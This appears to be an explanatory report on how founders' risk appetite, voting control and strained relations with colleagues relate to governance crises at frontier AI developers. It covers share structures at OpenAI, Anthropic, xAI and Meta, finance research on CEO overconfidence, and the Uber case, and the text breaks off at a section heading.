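# Founder and executive risk appetite and governance failures at frontier AI developers

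## What risk appetite, founder control and a governance crisis mean

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known, and a founder or co-founder leads each of them. When these leaders decide how fast to build, test and release a model, they commit billions of dollars of investors' money and can endanger people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk. Corporate governance is the system of rules and roles through which others, chiefly a board of directors, oversee such decisions and can overrule them.

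Several technology companies that seemed healthy have fallen into crisis within days, and observers have often blamed the leader's appetite for risk or treatment of colleagues. Whether that blame is fair depends partly on how the terms are defined. Commentators on a scandal use "risk-taking", "reckless" and "dishonest" almost interchangeably and tend to call any bad outcome a governance failure.

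### Risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a leader or organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Financial regulators have defined it most exactly. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written for banks and similar firms, define risk appetite as the risk an institution will assume within its "risk capacity", which is the most it could bear, given its resources, before breaching its legal and other obligations. Executives draft a written statement of the appetite, the board approves it, and managers turn it into limits for each line of business. Breaches of those limits should be reported to people who can act on them. Executives therefore pursue the risk and directors decide how much of it is acceptable, though in a company with a dominant founder,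 one person may in practice do both.

A large risk appetite is a preference and not a fault in itself, since few new companies would exist if nobody accepted a good chance of failure. Suppose that tests of a new AI model point to a one-in-ten chance of serious failure after release. A leader with a large risk appetite accepts that estimate and releases the model anyway, because the prize seems worth the risk. An overconfident leader looks at the same tests and mistakenly believes the chance is one in fifty. Researchers who study executives define overconfidence as a persistent overestimate of one's own firm's prospects, and they usually infer it when an executive holds stock options long after it would have been profitable to exercise them.

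Recklessness also involves fault. A reckless leader knows of a serious danger to others and goes ahead without a good reason, or skips an easy precaution. A leader who believes the chance of serious harm is one in ten but tells the directors it is one in fifty is dishonest, whatever his appetite for risk. Cautious managers also lie, sometimes to hide a loss they were afraid to report.

The differences between overconfidence, risk appetite and dishonesty affect what a case can prove and what would have helped. Better information can correct overconfidence, but it won't deter a leader who already understands the risk and wants to take it. A fraud conviction establishes dishonesty, but not whether risk appetite led to it. Outsiders may be unable to tell an overconfident release from a reckless one until documents or testimony come out.

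### A bet that suits the firm and harms outsiders

A leader can judge the odds correctly, tell the board the truth, serve the shareholders well and still do great damage. An invented example shows how. A company can release a product with a 90% chance of a $10bn gain. In the remaining 10% of cases the company loses $5bn and people outside it suffer harm worth $200bn. To find the expected result, multiply each outcome by its probability and add:

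- For the firm alone: 0.9 × $10bn − 0.1 × $5bn = a gain of $8.5bn.
- For the firm and outsiders together: $8.5bn − 0.1 × $200bn = a loss of $11.5bn.

A board that considers only the firm's finances should approve the release. It should approve even at far worse odds, because the firm expects to profit as long as the chance of failure is below two in three. When the effects on outsiders are included, the release is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 4.7%. Between those two figures, a competent, honest leader acting for shareholders would approve a release that the public would refuse.

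The danger in the example is a tail risk, the risk of a rare and very large loss, and most of the loss falls on others. Economists call this temptation to take risks at others' expense moral hazard, and the Financial Stability Board wrote its principles as part of an effort to reduce it at the largest banks. Making the firm pay for the harm reduces the temptation but does not remove it. If the firm has only $50bn to lose, it cannot pay out more than that, so its expected result under full liability is still a gain of $4bn.

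The legal form of some AI developers bears on this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. Directors under such a duty must consider the $200bn, but the law does not specify how much weight to give it.

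### How a board dismisses a chief executive

Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Venture capital firms that finance start-ups usually insist on board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the board's work as including hiring and firing senior managers, approving budgets and pay, and advising on long-term strategy. A majority of directors can ordinarily vote to dismiss the chief executive without having to prove misconduct.

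The dismissed leader may still own shares, however, and whoever controls a majority of shareholders' votes can normally replace the directors. Founder control is a founder's power to outvote or replace the board through shares, contracts or the loyalty of staff, and it usually comes from these voting rights. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that the board normally decides on removal, while controlling shareholders rely on their power to change the board (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Directors who know that a founder can replace them have good reason to hesitate before they vote.

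Supervoting shares, which carry several votes each, let a founder keep that power while owning a minority of the company. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everybody else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of all shares casts 10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. That is a majority once *s* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owned 13.4% of the company and held 60.6% of the votes on 1 October 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. The formula gives 60.7% for the same stake.

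Later that month Meta announced a class of non-voting shares to raise money for AI without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. A special committee had proposed that his extra votes should lapse if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. CNA reported that Zuckerberg indicated he would not support this. Geo News noted in *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) that holders of ordinary voting shares had no vote on the new class because he could approve it alone. Meta argued that the plan preserves its founder-led model and widens its sources of funds.

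Musk has stronger protection at SpaceX, the rocket company that now also contains his AI developer, xAI. Under the terms that Wang and Binnie reported, only holders of the ten-vote class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so a dissatisfied director cannot begin the ordinary procedure for removing him. Musk holds about 94% of that class and roughly 85% of all votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, published in May 2026 before the company listed. Shareholders will also struggle to go to court, because SpaceX adopted a Texas rule that blocks suits by holders of less than 3% of the stock and requires investors to use individual arbitration instead of class actions. SpaceX and Musk did not answer Reuters' request for comment, though the company's prospectus called him a driving force behind its growth and innovation. Musk said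 in 2025 that he wanted enough control of Tesla, his car company, to steer it but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

Such arrangements do not always hurt investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of the difference may be selection, because founders with the best prospects can demand the most control. Stock returns also exclude the $200bn that other people bear in the invented example.

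### Nonprofit parents, trusts and staff

A company can give the power to elect directors to someone other than its investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and since its reorganisation in October 2025 a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of the operating company and can remove any of them at any time. The foundation does not need a majority of the shares to do this, and it owned about a quarter of them at the reorganisation. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts* described the company in June 2026 as only "technically" under nonprofit control. This may be because the two boards largely overlap. As of April 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company. Such overlap leaves a parent with few independent sources of information about the company's board, even though it has full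 authority over it.

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, combines a trust with collective founder control. The Tech Portal reports in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) that the trust elects four of the seven directors, while a single share that the seven co-founders hold through their own company carries 50.1% of the vote on other matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that if the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes, and that the share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot outvote a board on his own, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk can.

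Nasdaq exempts companies under this kind of control from some of its usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters. In its filing, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

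Staff support can matter as much as votes. An AI company depends on a few hundred or a few thousand people whom competitors would hire immediately, so directors who dismiss a popular leader may lose most of the staff. That threat helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him in 2023. At Anthropic, employees also have formal votes on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

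The table shows the position at each of the five developers on the latest date these sources cover. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so Alphabet's managers can replace its head as they would any other executive. Founder control there belongs to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

| Developer | Who has control | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation | June 2026 | Daily Sabah |
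| Anthropic | A trust that elects four of seven directors; seven co-founders who jointly cast 50.1% of other votes | November 2026 | The Tech Portal |
| xAI | Elon Musk, with about 85% of the votes in SpaceX | May 2026 | Mint |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders have supervoting shares | May 2026 | Mint |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.6% of the votes | October 2026 | CNA |

### Governance failure and sudden crisis

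A governance failure occurs when the people who should oversee a company's leaders lack the information, authority or will to do so. Directors lack information if nobody tells them about a failed safety test. They lack authority if the founder can replace them for objecting. A lack of will is harder to observe. Directors may know enough and have the votes but do nothing because they are the leader's friends or the share price is rising.

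A sudden organisational crisis is an unplanned event that, within days or weeks, threatens a company's leadership or its ability to operate. The four kinds are the removal of a leader, a mass departure of staff, a forced halt to operations, and a collapse. Removal includes forced turnover, the researchers' term for a chief executive leaving because the board or investors required it. A halt is forced when an accident, a regulator, a court or a shortage of money leaves the leaders little choice. Planned successions, slow declines and lawsuits that last for years do not count, however serious they are.

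Crisis and governance failure often occur together, but either can occur alone. A board does its job if it dismisses a leader overnight after learning of a dangerous gamble, but the dismissal is still a crisis. A founder with voting control may ignore the directors for a decade without causing a crisis. Founder control makes a crisis over the leader's removal less likely, but it may make collapse more likely because a bad bet can continue for longer. The test also misses some of the worst outcomes. In the invented example, a rich company could absorb its $5bn loss and carry on under the same leader, while outsiders would be $200bn worse off.

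### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that leaders who take large risks make a sudden organisational crisis more likely, because they make more bets that can fail badly, and that strained relations with colleagues increase the chance further, because colleagues stop passing warnings up to them.

"Strained relations" means lasting distrust or conflict between a leader and the co-founders, senior staff or directors who work closely with or oversee that leader. The strain matters when people expect to lose their jobs or influence for speaking up, and so stay silent or leave. Frequent argument is not enough, because colleagues who argue openly are sharing what they know, and a demanding leader may hear more bad news than a pleasant one.

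The invented example shows the harm that silence can do. If the leader cares about outsiders as much as about the firm but believes that the chance of failure is 2%, he expects the release to bring the firm and outsiders a combined gain of $5.7bn, so he goes ahead. An engineer knows that the true figure is 10%, which turns the expected gain into an expected loss of $11.5bn, but she keeps quiet because the last person to raise a problem lost his job. The leader is then taking a much larger risk than he thinks, even though his appetite for risk has not changed.

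Bad relations can also cause a crisis even when no warning was lost. Directors may tire of a leader, or a team may quit over pay or credit. A case therefore supports the claim about warnings only if there is evidence that someone inside saw the danger and that this knowledge didn't reach anyone with the power to act on it. If the warning reached the leader and the leader overruled it, the explanation is the leader's risk appetite or judgement, or a weak board.

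## What large studies find about risk-taking and abrasive leaders

One company's history cannot show whether risk-taking leaders have crises more often than cautious ones, so researchers in finance and management have compared hundreds or thousands of chief executives. They could seldom observe what a leader believed or how colleagues felt about him, so they used indirect measures, such as whether he held stock options for too long or whether employees filed complaints. The strength of their evidence depends largely on how well these measures reflect a leader's actual traits.

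### Stock options as a sign of overconfidence

A stock option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, the exercise price, until an expiry date that is typically ten years away. Chief executives receive many options as pay and cannot sell them. Their careers also depend on the company, so a fall in its share price hurts them more than an ordinary investor. Once the share price is well above the exercise price, a cautious executive should exercise the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. One who keeps holding the options presumably expects the price to keep rising.

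Malmendier and Tate (2004) turned this reasoning into a measure of overconfidence in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005). In a 2015 review, they describe the approach as the most common in the field. They studied the chief executives of 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, using several tests. In one, an executive counts as overconfident if he ever keeps an option until its last year. In another, he must at least twice keep an option in its fifth year when the share price is more than 67% above the exercise price. A third test counts executives who bought company stock in more years than they sold it during their first five years in the sample.

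Later researchers have changed the threshold for classifying a CEO as overconfident. In *CEO Overconfidence and Stock Price Crash Risk*, Kim, Wang and Zhang (2016) require that the CEO held options more than 100% in the money on two occasions. In *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, Li and Tong cite Malmendier and Tate's count, which was based on how the business press described each executive. The share of leaders who qualify as overconfident varies greatly with the measure used.

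| Sign of overconfidence | Sample | Share who qualify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept an option until its last year | 661 executives | 13% | Malmendier and Tate |
| Twice kept options over 67% in the money | 113 executives who had the chance | 51% | Malmendier and Tate |
| Bought company stock more often than sold it | 158 long-serving executives | 61% | Malmendier and Tate |
| Twice kept options over 100% in the money | 17,568 company-years | 35% | Kim and colleagues |
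| Press coverage | 1,200 executives | 75% | Li and Tong |

Some of the spread arises because the groups differ, but the measures also agree only loosely about the same people. The correlation between the two option measures was 0.25, and between the 67% test and stock buying it was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. Malmendier and Tate took this as a sign that their measures capture the same effect, but 0.06 seems too low to support that.

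Malmendier and Tate's main result concerns investment. In their model, a rational chief executive keeps investing until the last dollar brings back one dollar. An overconfident one, who overestimates returns by a fraction Δ, continues until the last dollar brings back 1/(1 + Δ) dollars, or 80 cents if he overestimates returns by 25%. He also believes the market undervalues his company, so he is reluctant to fund investment by selling new shares and invests more when the company has cash. The data fit this account. For each extra dollar of cash flow, executives who had passed the 67% test raised investment by about 23 cents more than their peers did. When Malmendier and Tate used the last-year test instead and split the companies into fifths, the effect was significant only in the fifth that depended most on selling shares. Distorted investment need not cause a sudden crisis, however, and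 many companies waste money for years without one.

An executive might instead hold his options because he has good news that the market lacks. But then he should have profited from waiting, and those who held past the 67% mark beat the S&P 500 only about 46% of the time. He might also judge the odds correctly and simply have a large appetite for risk. Malmendier and Tate reply that such a person would borrow more freely, so his company's investment should depend less on its cash, and that ordinary risk tolerance cannot explain why some executives buy still more stock. This is a reasonable defence of their own result, but it helps less with studies of crashes and dismissals, where an appetite for risk and a misjudgement of it predict much the same outcomes.

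Lower ability may also explain some of what the literature attributes to overconfidence. In *What is CEO Overconfidence*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina compared detailed assessments of executives' personalities with the last-year option test. Executives who held options that long scored lower on general ability, and investment under less able executives depended on cash in the same way.

### Founders and wider swings in results

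Overconfident leaders do more damage when nobody can overrule them. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested whether a company's results vary more when one person makes the large decisions. Every executive misjudges some projects, but when several have to agree, their errors partly cancel. If four executives with equal influence err independently, the typical error in their average judgment is half that of one person. A group will therefore reject both more terrible ideas and more brilliant ones than a single leader would.

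Researchers studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500 list, excluding banks and utilities, over the years 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as powerful if he or she was a founder, was the only manager on the board, or held all the top titles. For each company, they predicted the monthly share return from the movement of the whole market, then measured the gap between the predicted and actual returns in either direction. After they allowed for size, age, debt, industry and the executive's own shareholding, the gaps were 18.5% larger under founders. Founder-led companies' returns also varied about 22% more over the whole period. The gaps were 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only manager on the board, and the effect of concentrated titles was too small to distinguish from chance.

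A 22% wider spread has its greatest effect on how often extreme returns occur. The average standard deviation of monthly returns in the sample, the usual measure of spread, was 9.4%. If returns followed a bell curve around zero, a monthly fall of at least three standard deviations, about 28%, would occur once in 740 months on average. With a 22% wider spread, falls and gains of that size would each occur about five times as often.

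Founders' companies also did better on average. With other factors held equal, their return on assets was about 1.7 percentage points higher, in a sample where the mean was 5.4%, and investors valued them more highly relative to book value. Adams and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the view that powerful executives mainly entrench themselves at shareholders' expense. But the average probably overstates how well founders' companies do, because the sample included only companies that were large in 1998 and so left out any founder who had ruined his company before then. The same selection probably makes the estimate of variability too low, since volatile companies are more likely to fail.

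A chief executive's power affected the variability of returns in industries where experts judged that managers have wide discretion, but had virtually no effect where managers have little room for choice, as in petroleum refining. Frontier AI development looks much more like the high-discretion industries, since developers have open choices about what to build and when to release it. Adams and colleagues found no relationship between the variability of results and whether the chief executive took part in choosing directors, which happened in 40% of company-years.

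*Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) provides evidence that founders are more overconfident than hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, more often issued earnings forecasts that were too high, and held on to their options in a way that implied they thought their shares were undervalued. The agreement among these different measures is reassuring, because Malmendier and Tate's measures agreed only loosely. However, the optimistic language may still be salesmanship, which founders have more practice at.

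### Bad news that arrives all at once

Kim and colleagues come closest to studying sudden crises. They asked whether overconfident leaders precede collapses in the share price, using a sample of 17,568 company-years between 1993 and 2010. They counted a company as having a "crash" in a given year if its return in at least one week, after removing market and industry movements, fell more than 3.2 standard deviations below its own average for that year. If returns followed a bell curve, about one week in a thousand would be that bad, and roughly 5% of company-years would contain a crash, but 17.2% did.

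An overconfident chief executive raised the chance of a crash in the following year by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the measure of overconfidence, which is 8% to 13% of the average risk. That increase would matter to an investor with hundreds of holdings, but it is little help in judging any particular leader. If the higher estimate is right and about a third of executives are overconfident, there would be about 19 crashes in a hundred company-years under overconfident leaders, compared with about 16 under the others.

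Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how such leaders handle bad news. When a project starts to lose money, a rational manager revises his estimate and closes it, but an overconfident one explains the warning away and keeps going. He may also withhold the news from investors because he sincerely believes that the project is good and that impatient shareholders would force him to abandon it. Losses accumulate until he can no longer conceal or ignore them, and then the market learns everything at once. This can happen without fraud or a selfish motive if the manager keeps believing in the project despite the evidence.

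On this account, better relations with colleagues might do little good, because the leader already hears the warnings and discounts them. Overconfidence had a stronger effect on crashes where the chief executive took a larger share of the top managers' combined pay, which Kim and colleagues treat as a sign that he dominates the team. The effect was weaker in companies whose accountants recognised losses promptly. Both results fit the idea that an overconfident leader is more dangerous when other people cannot bring bad news into the open.

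Kim and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that companies already likely to crash choose overconfident leaders. They measured overconfidence a year before the crash, controlled for earlier volatility and growth, and repeated the analysis without recently appointed executives. In a smaller sample of companies that changed leaders, they also found that crash risk rose or fell with the leader's overconfidence. These checks make reverse causation less likely, but an unmeasured feature of a company could still both attract confident people and cause crashes. Kim and colleagues also concede that tolerance for risk may account for part of the result.

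The larger limitation is that a share-price crash is at best loosely related to a sudden organisational crisis. The threshold for a crash depends on each company's own volatility, so a stable company can "crash" after a fairly small fall, while a volatile one can lose a quarter of its value in a week without qualifying. About one company in six has a crash in a given year, and most of these companies keep their leader and continue operating.

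### Who gets dismissed

Forced turnover is one kind of crisis that researchers can count directly. In *CEO optimism and forced turnover*, Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011) modelled a risk-averse chief executive who invests too little to serve shareholders' interests. Moderate optimism offsets this caution, but high optimism leads to overinvestment. Directors who act for shareholders should therefore dismiss the least and most optimistic chief executives more often than those in between, and the dismissals in the data matched this prediction. Li and Tong report that the sample contained 3,352 chief executives between 1992 and 2006, about a third of whom were classed as overconfident.

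The most pessimistic leaders were not the safest in their jobs, as they should have been if risk-taking alone caused dismissals. This suggests that directors react to poor judgement in either direction. Li and Tong note that the pattern in that study held only for companies with good corporate governance. They also mention that Choi and colleagues looked beyond the United States and found that boards tended to dismiss overconfident leaders whatever the quality of governance, so this limit may not apply everywhere.

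A dismissal is partly a sign that oversight works. A founder whom the directors cannot remove will not appear in a count of dismissals, however large the risks he takes. A low dismissal rate among controlling founders would therefore be poor evidence that they take fewer risks.

In a working paper, Li and Tong examined 1,063 changes of chief executive between 1992 and 2010, of which 356 were forced and 707 were retirements. Overconfident executives were again more likely to lose their jobs. After a dismissal, boards tended to choose a successor whose stock option record showed neither overconfidence nor excessive caution, and the overinvestment seen under the old leader shrank. After a retirement, the successor usually resembled the predecessor. Boards that promoted from within found it harder to change course, perhaps because chief executives surround themselves with like-minded managers.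 If so, colleagues may be less of a check on an overconfident leader, because the managers he picked may share his view of the odds and see nothing to warn about.

Counting dismissals is uncertain because companies often present a forced exit as a voluntary one. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates that between 38% and 55% of departures would not have happened if the company had performed well, which is well above the share that researchers usually class as forced. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2006) covers 1,590 departures between 1993 and 2001 and finds that boards also dismiss leaders for bad results in the whole industry. When the industry's part of a company's performance dropped from the top quarter to the bottom quarter, the probability of a forced departure rose by about half. Whether a leader who takes large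 risks keeps the job may therefore depend partly on how the industry is doing that year.

There is also evidence in favour of powerful chief executives. Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, found that boards dismiss them less often in uncertain times, and that they then perform better without receiving more pay, possibly because a secure leader can act quickly and is more willing to share information with the board. If so, directors may hear bad news sooner, because the executive reporting it has less to fear, and founder control would have a benefit as well as a drawback. However, Zheng's finding concerns average performance in uncertain periods, and the worst outcomes could still be worse under powerful executives.

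### The same leaders innovate more

Overconfident leaders are associated with benefits as well as crashes and dismissals, which may help explain why companies appoint them. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) used option holdings and press coverage from 1993 to 2003 to measure overconfidence. They found that companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share returns and spent more on research. These companies also obtained more patents, which other inventors cited more often, and they produced more patents and citations per dollar of research spending.

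The advantage appeared only in innovative industries. Li and Tong found that overconfident executives were also more common in those industries and more often stayed until retirement there. Boards in those industries may have learned that overconfidence helps. Or a general boom in technology shares may have rewarded optimists for a decade and hidden their mistakes.

A company may not need to keep a particular risk-taker to benefit from more innovation. Bereskin and Hsu (2011), who studied 1993 to 2005, also found more and better patents under overconfident leaders. But innovation also rose in the three and five years after a change of chief executive, and more so when the successor came from inside the company. A new leader with new projects and no long-standing commitments to defend can apparently raise innovation.

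For frontier AI developers, these results are the strongest argument against treating a large risk appetite as a defect. People who build such companies are likely to be good at finding projects that others would refuse. But patents and citations measure only what a company gains and what other inventors learn from it, not harm to people outside the company.

### Founder control before a company lists

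Most AI developers grew up as private companies, where the evidence on founders is less favourable. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, examined 6,130 American start-ups. He graded founder control by whether a founder remained chief executive and whether founders controlled the board. Each additional degree of control went with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. His explanation is that a founder needs other people's money and skills to grow the company, and those people ask for power in return, so a founder who refuses to share power keeps control of a smaller company.

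Differences between the samples explain much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the high average performance that Adams and colleagues found among founders. Founders who still run a Fortune 500 company have gone years without failing or being replaced, while Wasserman's sample includes many start-ups whose founders would never get that far. The link between founder control and valuation also runs in both directions, because investors may see no point in fighting for control of a weak company.

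Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tried to isolate the effect of replacing a founder on a start-up's performance. In a simple comparison, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse, as one would expect if investors replace founders when a company is in trouble. They then used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Fourteen states changed these laws between 1995 and 2016, making outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any one start-up. But when they used only the replacements that followed from these changes, they found that replacing the founder improved performance.

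This is the most convincing causal evidence in the group, because the law changed regardless of how any single founder behaved. It applies to companies whose decision depended on whether a suitable outsider was available, so it does not show what would happen at an AI developer whose staff would leave with the founder.

### Abrasive leaders and silent colleagues

Strained relations are much harder to find in company records than stock options, so researchers usually measure narcissism instead, meaning an inflated sense of one's own importance combined with a need for admiration. In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) scored 111 chief executives in the computer industry on indirect signs of narcissism: the prominence of the executive's photograph in the annual report and of his name in press releases, how often he said "I" in interviews, and how far his pay exceeded that of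 the next-highest-paid executive.

Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme and fluctuated more from year to year, but were on average neither better nor worse than those of other companies. This is close to what Adams and colleagues reported for powerful executives, which may not be a coincidence. A pay gap that Chatterjee and Hambrick treat as a sign of narcissism is nearly the same measure that Kim and colleagues treat as a sign of dominance. The gap looks the same whether a leader is paid far more than his colleagues because he is vain, because he controls the company, or because the board considers him exceptionally good.

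Narcissistic leaders also don't necessarily get on badly with their staff. Some are charming, and many harsh managers are not narcissists. The study therefore supports a link between narcissistic leaders and bold, variable strategy, but it does not show whether people in those companies were afraid to speak up.

O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018), in *"See You in Court"*, came closer to the problem of lost warnings. In a sample of 32 firms, those with more narcissistic chief executives faced more lawsuits, and the suits lasted longer. In follow-up experiments, participants who scored high on narcissism paid less attention to the objective odds when deciding whether to settle a case and were less willing to take expert advice. The experiments are more useful here than the sample of companies, which is too small to rule out much. They show that a leader who won't listen can cause harm even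 when nobody stays silent. Kim and colleagues' account of crashes also describes advice that was given but didn't change a decision.

Two studies of employees offer better support for the idea that people inside a company know about trouble early. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) analysed the text of employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers anonymously. The reviews helped predict corporate misconduct, even after accounting for a company's size, industry and past violations. Ordinary staff knew about the trouble before regulators acted on it. But the reviews reflect everything about a workplace, and a company with miserable employees may break rules for reasons unrelated to its chief executive.

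Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used the records of a firm that runs complaint hotlines for other companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more later had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less when they had them. The likely reason is that employees report problems when they trust the system, and managers can then fix them. But a well-run company might have both a busy hotline and few violations, so the study does not prove that extra complaints prevent lawsuits.

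Together, these four studies make the claim about silence plausible, because staff often know about problems and companies do better when employees speak up. But none of the studies follows a chief executive who strained relations with his colleagues, shows that warnings then stopped, and traces a crisis to their absence. The claim about risk-taking has much stronger support, from larger samples and several outcomes that point the same way, although each effect is small.

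### What listed companies cannot settle

The better-supported half still rests mainly on correlations, and a more basic doubt is how much chief executives matter at all. Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021) reports an analysis by Bris and Zargari of 3,692 chief executives in 2,103 firms worldwide. They argue that the usual methods do not rule out chance as the explanation for apparent differences between leaders. When results fluctuate, some executives will have long runs of success or failure by chance, which observers may attribute to character. This argument is weaker against studies that measure a trait first and then wait for the outcome, as Kim and colleagues did, than against those that compare leaders' records after the fact.

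Most of the large samples consist of listed American companies, and many of their leaders were hired managers. Founders led the company in only 9% of the company-years studied by Adams and colleagues. A listed company publishes audited accounts and has a share price that reacts to bad news within minutes. Until recently OpenAI and Anthropic had neither, and outsiders can take much longer to discover a problem at a private company. Kim and colleagues found that prompt recognition of losses weakens the effect of overconfidence, so the effect may be stronger in private companies. This extrapolation could be wrong if a few well-informed investors watch a private company more closely than thousands of shareholders watch a public one.

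The studies also leave out many outcomes. A mass departure of researchers or a forced halt after a safety failure would enter their data only if it moved the share price or led to the chief executive losing his job. Harm to outsiders appears only if it leads to a fine or a lawsuit. The studies can support the view that an overconfident leader with few checks makes extreme results for his own company somewhat more likely. They do not estimate how often such a leader endangers people who own none of its shares, or how much a bad relationship with his colleagues adds to the danger.

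## Uber and WeWork: investors remove founders who hold the votes

Uber and WeWork were private companies when they lost their founders, and the large studies mostly leave out private companies. Lawsuits and filings have since made public much of what the two companies' directors and investors knew. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company, in June 2017. Adam Neumann resigned as chief executive of WeWork, which rents out shared offices, in September 2019. Investors removed both men even though they had voting rights or contracts that should have protected them.

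### Uber expands against local rules

Kalanick became chief executive in December 2010, and by mid-2017 Uber operated in more than 600 cities. It often began carrying passengers before local officials had approved the service, arguing that taxi rules did not cover a company that only ran an app. Once enough residents relied on Uber, a ban would be unpopular. A New York Times summary from June 2017, archived as News Sniffer's *Uber Report*, described Kalanick as under fire for his "flouting of rules and norms". Uber took this risk openly, so its directors must have known about it.

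In March 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had for years used software called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and to stop those officials from getting rides. Uber said it used the tool against people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who helped officials to entrap drivers. It soon promised to stop using Greyball against regulators, but by August it faced subpoenas from federal prosecutors in California and New York. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested early in Uber, sued Kalanick that year. Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017) alleges that he knew about Greyball by mid-2016 and did not tell the board.

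### Susan Fowler's account and the Holder review

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left Uber two months earlier, published *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber*. She wrote that her manager had made sexual advances to her over the company's chat and that she had sent screenshots to human resources. According to Tech Worker Handbook's *Susan Fowler*, human resources told her that the manager was a "high performer" and that punishing him for a first offence would be unfair.

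In a statement reproduced in MetaFilter's *Reflecting On One Very, Very Strange Year At Uber* (2017), Kalanick called what she described "abhorrent" and said it was the first he had heard of it. If that was true, her warning had not got past a department that reported to him. Benchmark alleges that he knew about the wider problems and made them worse. Either way, Uber had the information long before its board acted.

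The next day Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling, where Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, was a partner. Investigators held more than 200 interviews and searched databases containing over three million documents. A second law firm examined 215 complaints of harassment and other misconduct, and Uber dismissed more than 20 people as a result, according to Business Insider's *Here's the 13-page report that's shaking up Uber's culture*.

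The board unanimously adopted every recommendation from Covington, and Uber published them on 13 June 2017. The first was to consider moving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other managers. Covington also recommended that Uber track complaints to identify managers with a history of them, and consider punishing proven harassment even when the offender was a high performer. Compliance staff were to be able to take serious matters to the board's audit committee without going through the chief executive. Covington also wanted Uber to drop company values that people had used to excuse bad behaviour, including "Toe-Stepping" and "Principled Confrontation".

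These proposals are good evidence that Uber's complaint channels worked badly and that its official values encouraged abrasive behaviour. They are weaker evidence about Kalanick. Uber kept the full report private, citing the need to protect employees who had complained, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings reached him or how many people stayed silent because of him.

### The letter of 20 June 2017

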